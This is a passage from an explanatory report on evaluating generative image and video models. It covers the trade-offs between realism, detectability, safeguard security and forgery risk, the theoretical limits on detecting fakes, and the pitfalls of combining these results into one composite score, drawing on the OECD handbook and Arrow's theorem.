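| 12.0 | 78.24 | 0.904 | Yes |

Raising the scale from 1.0 to 4.0 made the videos both better and easier to detect. Above 4.0, easier detection came with some loss of quality. The 10.0 setting is not on the Pareto front because 8.0 did better on both measures, but the gap is small and could be due to chance, with only 400 videos per setting. The front is also specific to this generator and detector, and a better version of either could move all the points.

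### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers can look for a trade-off by comparing many models, by changing one model, or by proving a mathematical limit.

A correlation across models shows which combinations of results exist today, but not whether one result causes the other, because models differ in many ways at once. Ma and colleagues' benchmark, AIGVDBench, includes 11 closed-source video generators with an average quality score of 79.1 and 20 open-source ones with an average of 77.8. The detector UnivFD had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.857 on the open generators and 0.653 on the closed ones. The closed generators' higher quality could have made detection harder, but so could the content of their videos alone. Those videos came from official demonstrations, users' posts and other mixed sources, while the open generators all worked from one controlled set of prompts. Another detector,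 Effort, did better on the closed generators, with 0.941 against 0.875.

Changing one model while holding everything else fixed gives better evidence of cause. The EasyAnimate experiment disproves the claim that higher quality always makes detection harder, but it cannot show what would happen with another generator or a different way of raising quality. When such an experiment does find that improving one dimension worsens another, it shows this only for the change tested, and someone may later find a change that avoids the loss.

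A mathematical limit applies to every possible detector, but only when its assumptions hold, and it constrains only the quantities in its formula. Researchers still have to measure how close real generators are to the limit.

### Realism against detectability

Ma and colleagues tested 33 detectors on AIGVDBench, which contains 422,000 generated videos and 20,000 authentic ones, all converted to the same compression format. In the main comparison, all the detectors except the general-purpose AI models were trained on Open-Sora's videos and then tested on videos from the other generators.

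The table lists, in order of quality, the 11 other open-source generators that the researchers ran from text prompts. DeCoF is a detector designed to use inconsistencies over time.

| Video generator | Quality score | Motion smoothness | Area under the ROC curve: UnivFD | Area under the ROC curve: DeCoF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX | 77.44 | 96.90 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| RepVideo | 77.60 | 93.07 | 0.812 | 0.895 |
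| AnimateDiff | 77.61 | 96.36 | 0.840 | 0.681 |
| AccVideo | 77.89 | 98.89 | 0.601 | 0.795 |
| HunyuanVideo | 78.03 | 98.37 | 0.695 | 0.798 |
| Pyramid-Flow | 78.24 | 96.23 | 0.974 | 0.966 |
| VideoCrafter | 78.26 | 95.35 | 0.976 | 0.908 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 78.92 | 94.80 | 0.847 | 0.907 |
| IPOC | 79.01 | 94.86 | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| EasyAnimate | 79.64 | 93.09 | 0.887 | 0.780 |
| Wan2.1 | 80.87 | 92.18 | 0.614 | 0.729 |

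Quality and detection were practically unrelated across the 11 generators, with a rank correlation of 0.05 for UnivFD and 0.03 for DeCoF. Wan2.1 fits a trade-off, since it had the highest quality and was the second-hardest generator for both detectors. But AccVideo had below-average quality and was even harder for UnivFD, while Pyramid-Flow, in the middle of the quality ranking, was one of the easiest for both.

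Ma and colleagues found that videos that scored higher on some components of quality, such as the sharpness and cleanness of the frames, tended to be harder to detect when the detectors were trained on videos from Open-Sora. When the detectors were trained on videos from LTX or Wan2.1 instead, higher-quality videos were often easier to detect. They conclude that a detector does well when the test videos resemble its training videos, regardless of quality.

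A second experiment with EasyAnimate supports this. The researchers varied the number of denoising steps, and quality peaked at the recommended 50. At that setting, the UnivFD detector trained on Open-Sora did worst, with an area under the curve of 0.867 against 0.920 or more at the other settings, while the version trained on AccVideo did best, with 0.887 against 0.833 or less.

*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1.43 million authentic and generated still images. The generated images came from 42 models, and each prompt described an authentic image, so that detectors could not tell the two apart by their typical subjects.

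They also selected an especially hard subset in stages and measured the average performance of existing detectors after each stage. Choosing pictures of a kind equally common in authentic and generated images lowered the average area under the ROC curve from 0.826 to 0.809. Keeping only the hardest generators lowered it to 0.723, and keeping only generated pictures that an AI judge rated at least 8 on every quality scale lowered it to 0.716.

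The choice of generator therefore mattered about 12 times as much as the final quality filter. Quality may still matter, though. An earlier filter had already removed failed pictures, and the hardest generators may mostly make good ones, so there may have been little variation in quality left to test.

How easily a generator's images can be detected also doesn't depend simply on the generator's quality or age. After training on REALIS, most detectors did poorly on images from Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo but relatively well on those from Imagen 4 Ultra, a recent proprietary model. When Gushchin and colleagues sorted pictures by subject, average detection differed by about 0.31 between generators but only 0.05 between subjects.

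REALIS also shows that a pooled correlation can mislead. Across all pictures, detection varied with the pictures' attractiveness, but much of this association came from which generators made the attractive pictures. It shrank markedly when each generator was weighted equally.

Neither benchmark isolates physical plausibility in its main results. The nearest measure is motion smoothness in AIGVDBench, which penalises jerks and jitter. Its rank correlation with detection in the table is also close to zero, at −0.05 for UnivFD and −0.02 for DeCoF. But physically impossible motion, such as a bridge gliding upwards, would still score well if it were smooth.

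In the guidance experiment, the motion smoothness score fell slightly as detection improved, from 95.7 at the lowest guidance setting to 93.7 at the highest. This fits the idea that unnatural motion makes fakes easier to detect. But detection also improved for UnivFD, which uses only single frames, so motion cannot be the whole explanation.

Making a generator's videos more physically realistic should weaken any detector that looks for physical errors. *MotionPhys* (2026) describes a detector that checks whether the paths of moving points in a video are physically consistent. If a generator learned to move debris correctly, this kind of detector would have fewer errors to find, while one that relies on pixel patterns might be unaffected. The trade-off between physical realism and detectability is plausible but unproven. To test it, researchers would have to improve the physics of one generator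 without changing its picture quality, and run the same detectors before and after.

### The limit on passive detection

Passive detection relies on whatever differences generation leaves behind, without a watermark. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a limit on it. The paper is about text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions, including those of authentic and generated video.

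The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV), which the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose debris appears to fall at the wrong speed in 30% of generated clips and in 10% of authentic ones, perhaps because those are in slow motion. If the clips differ in no other way, TV is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

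The area under the ROC curve of any detector then satisfies

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

A detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, because TV is the largest difference in probability between the two distributions for any event, including "the detector flags the clip". The ROC curve therefore cannot enter a triangle in the graph's top left corner with two shorter sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle's area from that of the unit square leaves 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same expression.

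The area can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 with a TV of 0.2, and at most 0.875 with a TV of 0.5. A detector that catches 90% of generated clips and wrongly flags 1% of authentic ones needs a TV of at least 0.89. Even the best detector can't always reach the maximum area. In the debris example, the only useful rule is to flag clips with the wrong speed, which gives an area of only 0.60.

If the developer corrects the physics so that only 10% of generated clips show the wrong speed, TV falls to zero and no detector can do better than guessing. This is the strongest argument that realism and detectability conflict, but TV counts every statistical difference, including ones no viewer could see. A generator can therefore become more convincing to people and still leave pixel patterns that a program can detect. The theorem does not imply that making a video look more real must make it harder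 to detect.

The theorem also doesn't show that generators are approaching the limit. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV falls as language models advance. They supported this by training small models on artificial text simple enough to calculate TV exactly, and it fell as the models grew. Their TV estimates for the output of GPT-2, an early language model, were also lower for larger versions. They acknowledge that the true TV of real text is extremely hard to estimate. None of these experiments involved images or video.

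The limit is also less severe for a collection of files. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. If an account posts 20 clips, all authentic or all generated, and a detector counts the clips with the wrong speed, TV rises from 0.2 to about 0.76 and the ceiling rises from 0.68 to about 0.97. That could help a platform investigating an account, but not a newsroom with a single viral clip.

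A watermark raises the theorem's ceiling on detector performance by deliberately making the distributions differ, which makes TV much larger. If a matching program finds the watermark in 95% of a provider's videos and in virtually no authentic ones, TV is at least about 0.95, so the ceiling is nearly 0.999. The difference only has to be detectable by the program, so a watermarked video can look perfectly realistic. If someone removes the watermark, TV falls and the detector must again rely on accidental traces.

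In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) start from the extreme case in which generated and authentic images have exactly the same distribution. They prove that even the best possible detector can then do no better than always guessing the more common class, which is right 50% of the time if half the images are generated. A generator can in principle keep improving until it reaches this point, which is why they call the contest unwinnable.

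Their experiments, however, show that detection can remain easy well short of that point and its difficulty depends on the data. They trained the same kind of small diffusion model on each of 19 image datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs of food, then trained six detectors on the results. They estimated each dataset's complexity by measuring how much a lossless compression program could shrink it.

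Averaged over the six detectors, accuracy was 76% to 82% on the four simplest datasets, 95% to 99% on the next five, and 80% to 94% on the ten most complex. Aczel and colleagues explain that a generator can copy simple images almost perfectly, while its mistakes are hard to spot in highly varied data. Detection is easiest in between, where the generator makes errors and the data are regular enough for those errors to stand out.

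The decline on complex data mostly affected the weaker detectors. The best one, a pretrained image classifier retrained for this task, was at least 96.8% accurate on each of the ten most complex datasets. Its lowest accuracy on any dataset was 93.8%, for handwritten Japanese characters. Detection may eventually become impossible, but these detectors could still distinguish generated images from real ones.

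The number of pixels also affected detection. When Aczel and colleagues raised the resolution of a set of medical images from 32×32 to 128×128 pixels, the generator reproduced fine detail poorly and detection improved. But in REALIS, detectors did worse on the highest-resolution images and missed more of the generated ones. These results need not conflict, because Aczel and colleagues trained new detectors on the same subject at each resolution, while REALIS compared different pictures. Neither result supports a general rule that higher resolution makes fakes easier or harder to catch.

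The complexity experiments used only 32×32 images and generators that did not take text prompts. They are good evidence that detectability depends on more than the quality of the generator, but poor evidence of how detectable today's video models are.

### Capability against security

The harmful generation rate is the bypass rate multiplied by the share of accepted requests that result in harmful output. Model Y, the hypothetical video model that refuses nothing, produces harmful videos for 25% of prohibited requests. If training raised that share to 75%, its provider would have to refuse two-thirds of these requests to keep the harmful generation rate at 25%.

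Greater capability creates more risk in this sense, and controlling for capability does not remove that risk. But this is no reason to prefer a weak model, because a provider can improve capability and security together if its safeguards can distinguish prohibited requests from acceptable ones. Refusing prohibited requests then takes nothing away from users who make acceptable ones.

Evaluators could test whether better models are less secure for reasons other than their greater skill by pairing each prohibited request with a harmless one that is equally difficult to generate. Suppose a model produces harmful videos for 20% of the prohibited requests and succeeds with 40% of the harmless ones, and a later version reaches 40% and 80%. Both rates have doubled, so the ratio of the harmful rate to the harmless rate is still one half. The new version is more dangerous, but its safeguards are no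 less effective. If the ratio had risen, the safeguards would have become less effective.

The studies of real generators do not make this comparison across a range of capability. Leng and colleagues came closest, but they used their harmless prompts to count damaged pictures, not to compare safeguards. The reported correlations between capability and harmful output could therefore reflect greater skill, weaker security or both.

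Greater capability could plausibly make a model either less safe or safer. In VMDT, disguised requests often got past the filters, but the video model then failed to render them. A more capable model would remove that accidental protection, though better language understanding could also help it detect disguised requests. Understanding alone is not enough, since GPT-Image-2 identified every false claim in EpiReal-Bench and still illustrated most of them.

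The evidence for a trade-off between security and usefulness is more direct. Among the five systems that Cheng and colleagues tested, those that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse more acceptable ones. This is only a correlation across a few products, and DALL·E 3 had very different refusal rates in ChatGPT and in the developer interface, which suggests that the loss of usefulness depends heavily on how a provider builds its safeguards. A better filter might block harmful prompts without refusing more acceptable ones.

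### Security against forgery risk

Stronger security should usually reduce forgery risk, because a model that refuses to make a forgery prevents it. The best evidence is an experiment in which Ye and colleagues had image generators check a claim before illustrating it. This worked much better on Nano Banana 2 than on Grok Imagen 2.0.

It is unknown how much over-refusal would increase, because the experiment included only false claims. It is also unclear whether there would be fewer forgeries overall. A forger refused by one provider can try another or run an open model without safeguards. If many do so, the first provider's security score will improve, but the public will see just as many fakes.

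Watermarks, by contrast, leave the forgery intact and make it easier to identify afterwards. They reduce the harm only if a platform, newsroom or viewer checks for them and acts on the result. The studies discussed here do not measure how often that happens or how many people it saves from being deceived.

A watermark may reduce picture quality, but it does not cause the system to refuse more requests. A refusal filter does not interfere with the watermark on the pictures the system returns, so a provider can use both. Nothing in the evidence suggests that security and traceability inherently conflict.

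Improving one dimension may indirectly worsen another. If major providers refuse to generate false claims and watermark everything else, determined forgers have a reason to move to generators that do neither. Passive detectors would then face a larger share of the difficult cases, and viewers might wrongly treat a missing watermark as a sign of authenticity. Both are plausible predictions about how people would behave, but testing the generators alone cannot confirm them.

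The newer versions of Stable Diffusion were safer, but their images were harder for old detectors to recognise. This is weak evidence that safety and detectability directly conflict, because the detectors may simply not have been trained on images from those versions.

### Interactions among image dimensions

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Image Generation*, a paper from the computer vision conference ICCV, set out to measure interactions systematically. Their benchmark, TRIG-Bench, has four main dimensions, divided into ten narrower ones:

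| Main dimension | Narrower dimensions |
|---|---|
| Image quality | Realism, originality, aesthetics |
| Task alignment | Content, relations between objects, style |
| Diversity | Specialised knowledge, handling of ambiguous prompts |
| Robustness | Toxicity, bias |

Each of the 40,200 test cases targets two of the ten dimensions. For example, a prompt for a comic-style painting of a castle to the left of a river tests both style and the position of objects. The researchers evaluated 14 models on making pictures from text, editing pictures, and placing a given subject in a new scene.

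A picture's score on one dimension comes from the probabilities that a judge model gives to ratings such as good, medium and bad when asked to choose one. If the judge gives 60% to good, 30% to medium and 10% to bad, and the ratings are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.75. Multiplying this by the highest probability, 0.6, as a measure of confidence, gives a final score of 0.45.

Because of the confidence step, a picture that the judge considers equally likely to be good or medium scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, while one it considers certainly medium scores 0.5, even though the first picture is at least as good under either rating. Some apparent interactions could therefore reflect the judge's uncertainty.

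For each model and each pair of dimensions, Zhang and colleagues plot one point per picture and sort the pattern into one of four types:

- **Synergy** means that at least 80% of the pictures score above a set threshold on both dimensions.
- **Bottleneck** means that at least half score below a set threshold on both.
- **Tilt** is meant to capture cases where a high score on one dimension often comes with a low score on the other. The test is whether at least one and a half times as many points lie above a fitted line as below it.
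- **Dispersion** covers the remaining pairs if their rank correlation is 0.7 or less.

The tests behind these labels find correlations among a model's pictures and cannot establish causes. A model that does well on two unrelated dimensions will show synergy, even if improving one would do nothing for the other. Similarly, an uneven spread of points around a line does not prove a trade-off.

In text-to-image models, the researchers report that realism, originality and content tend to improve together. They suspect that developers have tuned their models to the few qualities that older benchmarks could measure. They also report that originality tends to conflict with style, and realism with the handling of ambiguous prompts. Their explanations, such as competition for a model's limited capacity, are plausible, but the researchers did not test them. In one example from Janus-Pro, a picture with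 people in the right positions looked less realistic than one that swapped the man and the woman.

Across the seven text-to-image models, however, average originality and style scores rise together, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Originality and style can therefore conflict within one model's pictures even when they are positively correlated across models.

TRIG-Bench provides little information about physical plausibility, security or forgery risk. The supplement to *Trade-offs in Image Generation* describes realism as "physical plausibility", but the criteria also include sharpness, texture and lighting, so an image's realism could improve while its physics stayed the same. Toxicity and bias are the only safety measures, and the benchmark does not test detectability. The supplement gives a conflict between following the prompt and avoiding toxic content as a reason for testing that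 pair, but does not report it as a result.

The scores are some evidence that models can improve on many dimensions together. Tuning guided by the measured trade-offs raised all ten scores of Sana, an open image model, though several rose by only 0.01. Before any tuning, DALL·E 3 had the highest average of the seven text-to-image models on all ten dimensions, including toxicity, where a higher score is better. It is therefore the only model on the Pareto front for these averages, and each of the other six could in principle improve on all ten dimensions.

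## Can three results be combined into one score?

A composite score combines results on several dimensions into one number. To compute one, evaluators have to make the measures point in the same direction, put them on a common scale, choose weights and then aggregate. The choices they make at each step can change the ranking, but any sensible formula will rank a model first if it beats its rivals on every dimension, as DALL·E 3 did on the TRIG-Bench averages.

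Governments and researchers face the same problem of combining several results into one score when they rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to do this well. It cites a review of more than 160 composite indices of country performance and uses one of them, the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, to show how technical choices change a ranking.

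Suppose evaluators give each of three hypothetical video models separate scores from 0 to 100 for physical plausibility, security and forgery risk. Higher scores are better, so a high forgery score means a low risk.

| Model | Physical | Security | Forgery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 30 | 66.7 |
| B | 65 | 66 | 64 | 65.0 |
| C | 55 | 90 | 52 | 65.7 |

A has the highest average, even though it does far worse than the others on forgery.

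### Making every measure point the same way

A high plausibility score is good and a high bypass rate is bad, so evaluators have to reverse one of them before adding. They usually subtract the bypass rate from 100, which turns a rate of 20% into a security score of 80. With this method, cutting the bypass rate from 2% to 1% adds only one point, the same as cutting it from 41% to 40%, even though it halves the number of prohibited requests that get through.

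The evaluators also have to decide what counts as zero. Suppose the forgery scores come from a detector whose area under the ROC curve is 0.65 on A's videos, 0.82 on B's and 0.76 on C's. If the evaluators set chance (0.5) at zero and perfect detection (1.0) at 100, they get the 30, 64 and 52 in the table. If they instead multiply the areas by 100, they get 65, 82 and 76, and A's lead over C in the average grows from 1 point to 4.7.

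Some measures, such as visual realism, have no agreed direction at all, so a composite that includes them has to take a side.

### Putting the results on a common scale

Normalisation converts results in different units to a common scale. Min-max scaling does this by giving the worst model in the comparison 0 and the best model 1:

*x*′ = (*x* − min) / (max − min)

A's security score becomes (80 − 66) / (90 − 66), or 0.58. Doing the same for every score gives a different winner.

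| Model | Physical | Security | Forgery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.528 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.429 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.549 |

C now leads, although the evaluators still weight the three dimensions equally. The security scores span only 24 points, compared with 35 for physical plausibility and 34 for forgery. Dividing by a smaller range makes each security point count more, so security gets about 42% of the weight on the original scale.

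The result also depends on which models are compared. Suppose the evaluators add a model, D, with scores of 20, 66 and 30. D is no better than A, B or C on any dimension, but it lowers the worst physical score from 55 to 20.

| Model | Average without D | Average with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| B | 0.429 | 0.548 |
| C | 0.549 | 0.716 |
| D | – | 0.000 |

B overtakes A, though neither model changed. The range of physical scores has doubled from 35 to 70, which halves the value of each physical point, and A's advantage over B was mostly in physics. A company that wanted its model B to beat A could therefore submit D.

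The OECD warns that extreme values can distort min-max scaling and that the method can magnify small differences between results. For example, PhyMetric's four video models scored less than five points apart, which is smaller than the effect of switching judges. Min-max scaling would stretch that gap to the full range from 0 to 1.

Standardisation, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, also depends on which models take part. Fixed reference points avoid this problem. If the evaluators decide in advance that each scale runs from 0 to 100, adding D does not change the scores of A, B and C. They still have to justify those end points, and different end points can favour different models, as the detector example shows.

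### Choosing the weights

With weights *w* that add up to 1, the weighted arithmetic mean of three scores is

*M* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃

If security gets half the weight and physical plausibility and forgery get a quarter each, A scores 70.0, B 65.3 and C 71.8, so C wins on the original scores too. Any of the three can win, depending on the weights. If physical plausibility and forgery split the remaining weight equally, B comes first when security's weight is below about 24%, A when it is between 24% and 39%, and C when it is above 39%.

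The OECD describes all weights as essentially value judgements, whatever method produces them. It points out that equal weights are also a choice, and that they can hide the lack of a reason for choosing them.

The handbook's test on the Technology Achievement Index shows how much the weighting method can matter. Factor analysis, which derives weights from the correlations between indicators, gave technology exports 6% of the total weight. Exports got 21% when experts compared the indicators in pairs and stated which was more important. South Korea ranked fifth of 23 countries with factor analysis or equal weights and second with the experts' weights. Finland came first or tied for first under all five methods tested, so a reader could trust its rank much more than South Korea's.

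The weights in a weighted mean determine how many points on one measure make up for a point lost on another. If security has half the total weight and physical plausibility a quarter, one security point makes up for two physical points. Most people think of a weight as a measure of importance, so an expert who calls security "twice as important" may never have considered that trade. The meaning of the trade also changes if someone rescales either measure.

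The test data don't show how many physics errors would be as bad as one forged identity. A tracking program can measure how much momentum disappears in a collision, and a detector can measure how often fake videos of real people go unnoticed, but neither measures how bad the failure is. Debris that falls too slowly may spoil a shot in a film, while a convincing fake may lead to someone losing her job. Improving the model's physics does nothing to compensate her. Statistical methods such as factor analysis don't solve this problem, because correlations between test results contain no information about harm.

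Data on the consequences of each kind of failure would help to combine the results. An insurer that knew how many clips a customer would make, how often each kind of failure led to a loss and how much those losses cost could add up the expected losses in money. It would still have to put a price on a ruined reputation, which is a moral judgement. The total would also apply only to that customer. For a company that trains robots on generated video, for example, a physics error could easily be the more expensive failure.

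Evaluators who can't derive weights can ask people for them. In a budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the average allocations become the weights. The OECD advises choosing experts who know the whole subject rather than single indicators. It adds that ordinary voters are the right people to ask about the broadest questions, such as how to weigh economic, social and environmental goals. By the same reasoning, a physicist, a security tester and a forensic analyst can each run their own test well but have no special authority to decide how much each result should count.

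### Counting the same thing twice

Adding a test can change the weights unintentionally. Suppose the evaluators add a second physics test that gives A, B and C the same scores as the first. If they average all four results, A scores 72.5, B 65.0 and C 63.0. C drops from second place to last because physics now has half the weight.

Real suites could produce a much larger imbalance. PVBench has 25 physical dimensions. If someone averaged them equally with a bypass rate, a harmful generation rate and one detection score, physics would account for 25 of the 28 scores, or 89% of the weight. Averaging within physics, security and forgery first, and then across the three, prevents this.

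However, two measures can be highly correlated without either being redundant. The OECD gives the example of an index of firms' readiness for electronic business, in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Whether to reduce their combined weight depends on whether they describe different things that matter, which the correlation alone cannot show. The same question applies to the bypass rate and the harmful generation rate. Evaluators need both to detect the capability confound, so it makes sense to report both but count them together as one security result.

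### How much compensation to allow

Compensation in a composite score means that a good result on one dimension can offset a bad one on another. The arithmetic mean allows this without limit, so A's 90 for physics makes up for its 30 for forgery. In TrustGen's average, a strong privacy score also made up for CogView-3-Plus's lower safety score.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them. With equal weights it is

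*G* = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃)^(1/3)

The minimum, min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃), uses only a model's worst score. The table shows what each formula does to the original scores.

| Formula | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 66.7 | 65.0 | 65.7 | A |
| Arithmetic mean, half the weight on security | 70.0 | 65.3 | 71.8 | C |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 60.0 | 65.0 | 63.6 | B |
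| Minimum | 30 | 64 | 52 | B |

Under the geometric mean, the trade-off between scores depends on the scores a model already has. One extra forgery point raises A's combined score about as much as three extra physical points, because A's physical score is three times its forgery score. For B, one forgery point has about the same effect as one physical point. The OECD gives the example of two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Their arithmetic means are equal, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The first country would therefore raise its combined score most by improving in its weak areas, and the same is true for A's developer.

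The geometric mean limits compensation but does not prevent it. A model with A's forgery score of 30 could still match B by scoring 100 for physics and 91.5 for security. Using the minimum prevents compensation but discards nearly all the other information, so A would still score 30 if its security score fell from 80 to 31.

Both formulas also depend heavily on where zero is set. If the evaluators had used the unadjusted detector areas of 65, 82 and 76, A would have won by the geometric mean, with 77.6 to B's 70.6 and C's 72.2, and tied with B on the minimum. Min-max scaling would make all three geometric means zero, because each model is worst at something and would score zero on it. Evaluators therefore still need to decide what the scores mean, even if they choose a formula that limits how much high scores can offset low ones.

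Weighted means also assume what economists call preference independence, which means that the rate at which one dimension trades against another doesn't depend on the rest. The OECD gives a counterexample from ecology, where several acidifying pollutants together damage plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, in generated video, poor detectability matters more when the safeguards let fake news reports through, and hardly matters if the model refuses to make them. Better physics improves a training film, but in a fake that has already passed the filters it removes a clue that the video is fake, and a fixed weight can't count the same quality as a benefit in one case and a harm in the other.

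### What follows from Arrow's theorem

Ranking the models on each dimension, in the hope of avoiding exchange rates, would not separate A, B and C. Each model comes first once, second once and third once, so their average ranks are equal.

Majority voting fails too. A beats B on physics and security, B beats C on physics and forgery, and C beats A on security and forgery. The result is a cycle with no winner, a problem Condorcet described in elections in 1785. This example was chosen to produce a cycle. Without ties, three measures can rank three models in 216 combinations, and only 12 of them produce one.

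In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for benchmarks, with models as the candidates and tests as the voters. With at least three models, no method that turns several rankings into one complete and consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions:

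- No single test always decides the overall order.
- If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

Anyone who combines several rankings into one must therefore give up at least one condition. Averaging the ranks violates independence. When D joins the comparison, C's average rank stays at 2.0, while A and B each slip to 2.17 because each ties with D on one dimension. Adding D thus breaks the three-way tie among A, B and C, although D has no bearing on how they compare with one another. Majority voting satisfies independence but sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

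Zhang and Hardt show the same fault in the win rate, a popular measure of how often a model beats a random rival on a random test. In their example, two of three models tie with 10 wins each over nine tests. Adding a fourth model gives one of them 19 wins and the other 16 (the paper prints 17), although the original three stay in the same order on every test.

Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for all possible inputs, but a particular set of results may still produce a sound overall ranking. The theorem does not apply to methods that use the scores themselves. On a fixed scale, the arithmetic mean of A and B depends only on their own results, so D cannot affect their order. But this method works only if the evaluators accept that a point on one dimension is worth a certain number of points on another, and the theorem cannot be used to find that number. Min-max scaling also uses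 scores, yet D can still reverse the order of B and A, so avoiding the theorem does not guarantee a stable ranking.

### Diversity and stability in existing benchmarks

Zhang and Hardt also measured how fragile existing rankings are. They compared a benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the order of the models varies between its tests, with its sensitivity to changes that should not matter. Diversity is 0 if all the tests give the same order and 1 if there is no overall agreement. A, B and C would score 1.

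For seven benchmarks that average scores, the researchers simulated replacing some correct answers in each test with random ones. This pulls every model's score towards chance without changing the order within the test. They then searched for the mixture of noise that changed the overall ranking most. Diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 across the benchmarks when the researchers measured sensitivity by the share of model pairs that changed order, and 0.77 when they used the largest change in any one model's rank.

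On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a diverse benchmark of language models, the worst-case noise could move a model about 85 places in a list of 100. Even when the researchers kept at least half of each test's answers unchanged, one model could move about 45 places.

These changes are arguably not irrelevant, because adding noise to a test shrinks the gaps between models on that test, which affects the average in the same way as giving the test a smaller weight. The experiment therefore mainly shows that rankings on diverse benchmarks depend on the weights, as the ranking of A, B and C does. It is also designed to find the worst case, and evaluators would not normally randomise nearly all the answers in a test.

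For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, the researchers took the top fifth of the models and searched for the weaker models that would most change their order if included. The correlations were lower, 0.61 and 0.50, perhaps because some results were missing and had to be estimated to calculate diversity. Seven of the 11 benchmarks came from HEIM, a suite for text-to-image models. On its automatic test of aesthetics, adding weaker models could reverse the order of 40% of the pairs in the top fifth. HEIM covers 26 models, so the top fifth is only about five, and the largest move was about two places, which could easily change which model comes first.

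None of these benchmarks combines physics, security and forgery. All three are worth measuring because their results can disagree, but Zhang and Hardt found that overall rankings are least stable when results disagree. Evaluators can check their own suite's diversity and sensitivity with *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from Social Foundations of Computation.

### When the rankings agree enough

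*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this line of work is too pessimistic. Arrow's theorem requires a method to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real measures don't produce them all. For example, accuracy tests tend to agree with one another, and larger models tend to be both more accurate and slower.

The researchers identify patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. The best known is single-peakedness, in which the models can be arranged along a line so that scores on each measure peak at one point and fall with distance on either side. Three models meet this condition exactly when at least one of them is not last on any measure. A, B and C don't meet it, because C is last on physics, B on security and A on forgery. If A's forgery score rose from 30 to 55, A would no longer be last on any measure. It would then beat each of the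 other models on two of the three measures, and B would beat C.

To see how common such patterns are, Gordienko and colleagues used results for language models on 57 academic subjects, with four measures of accuracy and two of efficiency. They tried 198,702 small combinations of models and measures and found a consistent majority ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same size. Still, in 51 of the 57 subjects, at least one combination produced a cycle.

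Three accuracy measures always gave a consistent ranking, but one accuracy measure combined with running time and output length did so in only 81% of cases. Consistent rankings were also less common with larger sets of models. Physical plausibility, security and forgery risk differ from one another at least as much as accuracy and speed do, so the 81% figure is probably the better guide to how often they would rank models consistently.

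When no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, evaluators can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. For the invented models, that group is A, B and C, but not D. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, an online collection of machine learning results, 40 gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had an outright winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shorter list of models.

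Majority voting also has weaknesses. It ignores the size of the gaps, so A beats B by two dimensions to one even though A is 34 points behind on forgery. Each measure gets one vote, so adding a redundant physics test would count physics twice here too. The method replaces the exchange rate with the assumption that all wins are equal, which also needs to be justified.

### When is a single score defensible?

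The best argument for a composite score is that people will combine the results anyway. A buyer who reads three scores and picks one model has weighed them, perhaps without noticing. A published formula applies the same judgement to every model and lets others challenge it. The OECD says composites are easier for the public to interpret than a long list of indicators and can draw attention to a problem. It takes no side between supporters of composites and critics who consider the weights too arbitrary, but it holds that the lack of objective weights does not invalidate a composite if the whole process is transparent.

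A combined score needs to be transparent so that readers can see whose judgement it reflects, but that judgement may still not suit their purpose.

The case for combining results is strongest when they measure the same thing. Tests of whether objects fall, collide and float correctly can reasonably form one physical score, because an average over many tests depends less on the quirks of any one. The weights still matter, but a poor choice usually distorts the score less when the tests broadly agree.

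A score across all three dimensions is also defensible for a single organisation with a known use. It should choose the weights and end points before seeing the results, and set gates for any failure it would never accept. Suppose a robotics company generates training clips that never leave its laboratory. It might give physical plausibility 70% of the weight, security 25% and forgery 5%. A then scores 84.5, B 65.2 and C 63.6, and A would still lead after moderate changes to the weights. The company would still need to test separately whether the clips show dangerous actions.

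A social media platform that offers a video tool to the public might choose weights of 10%, 30% and 60% instead. B would then score 64.7, C 63.7 and A 51.0. Because B leads C by only one point, the platform would do better to compare the two directly than to rely on the total. The case for a single score is weakest for a public leaderboard, because its readers include both the robotics company and the platform, and no one set of weights suits both.

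## How certain are the scores, and how should they be reported?

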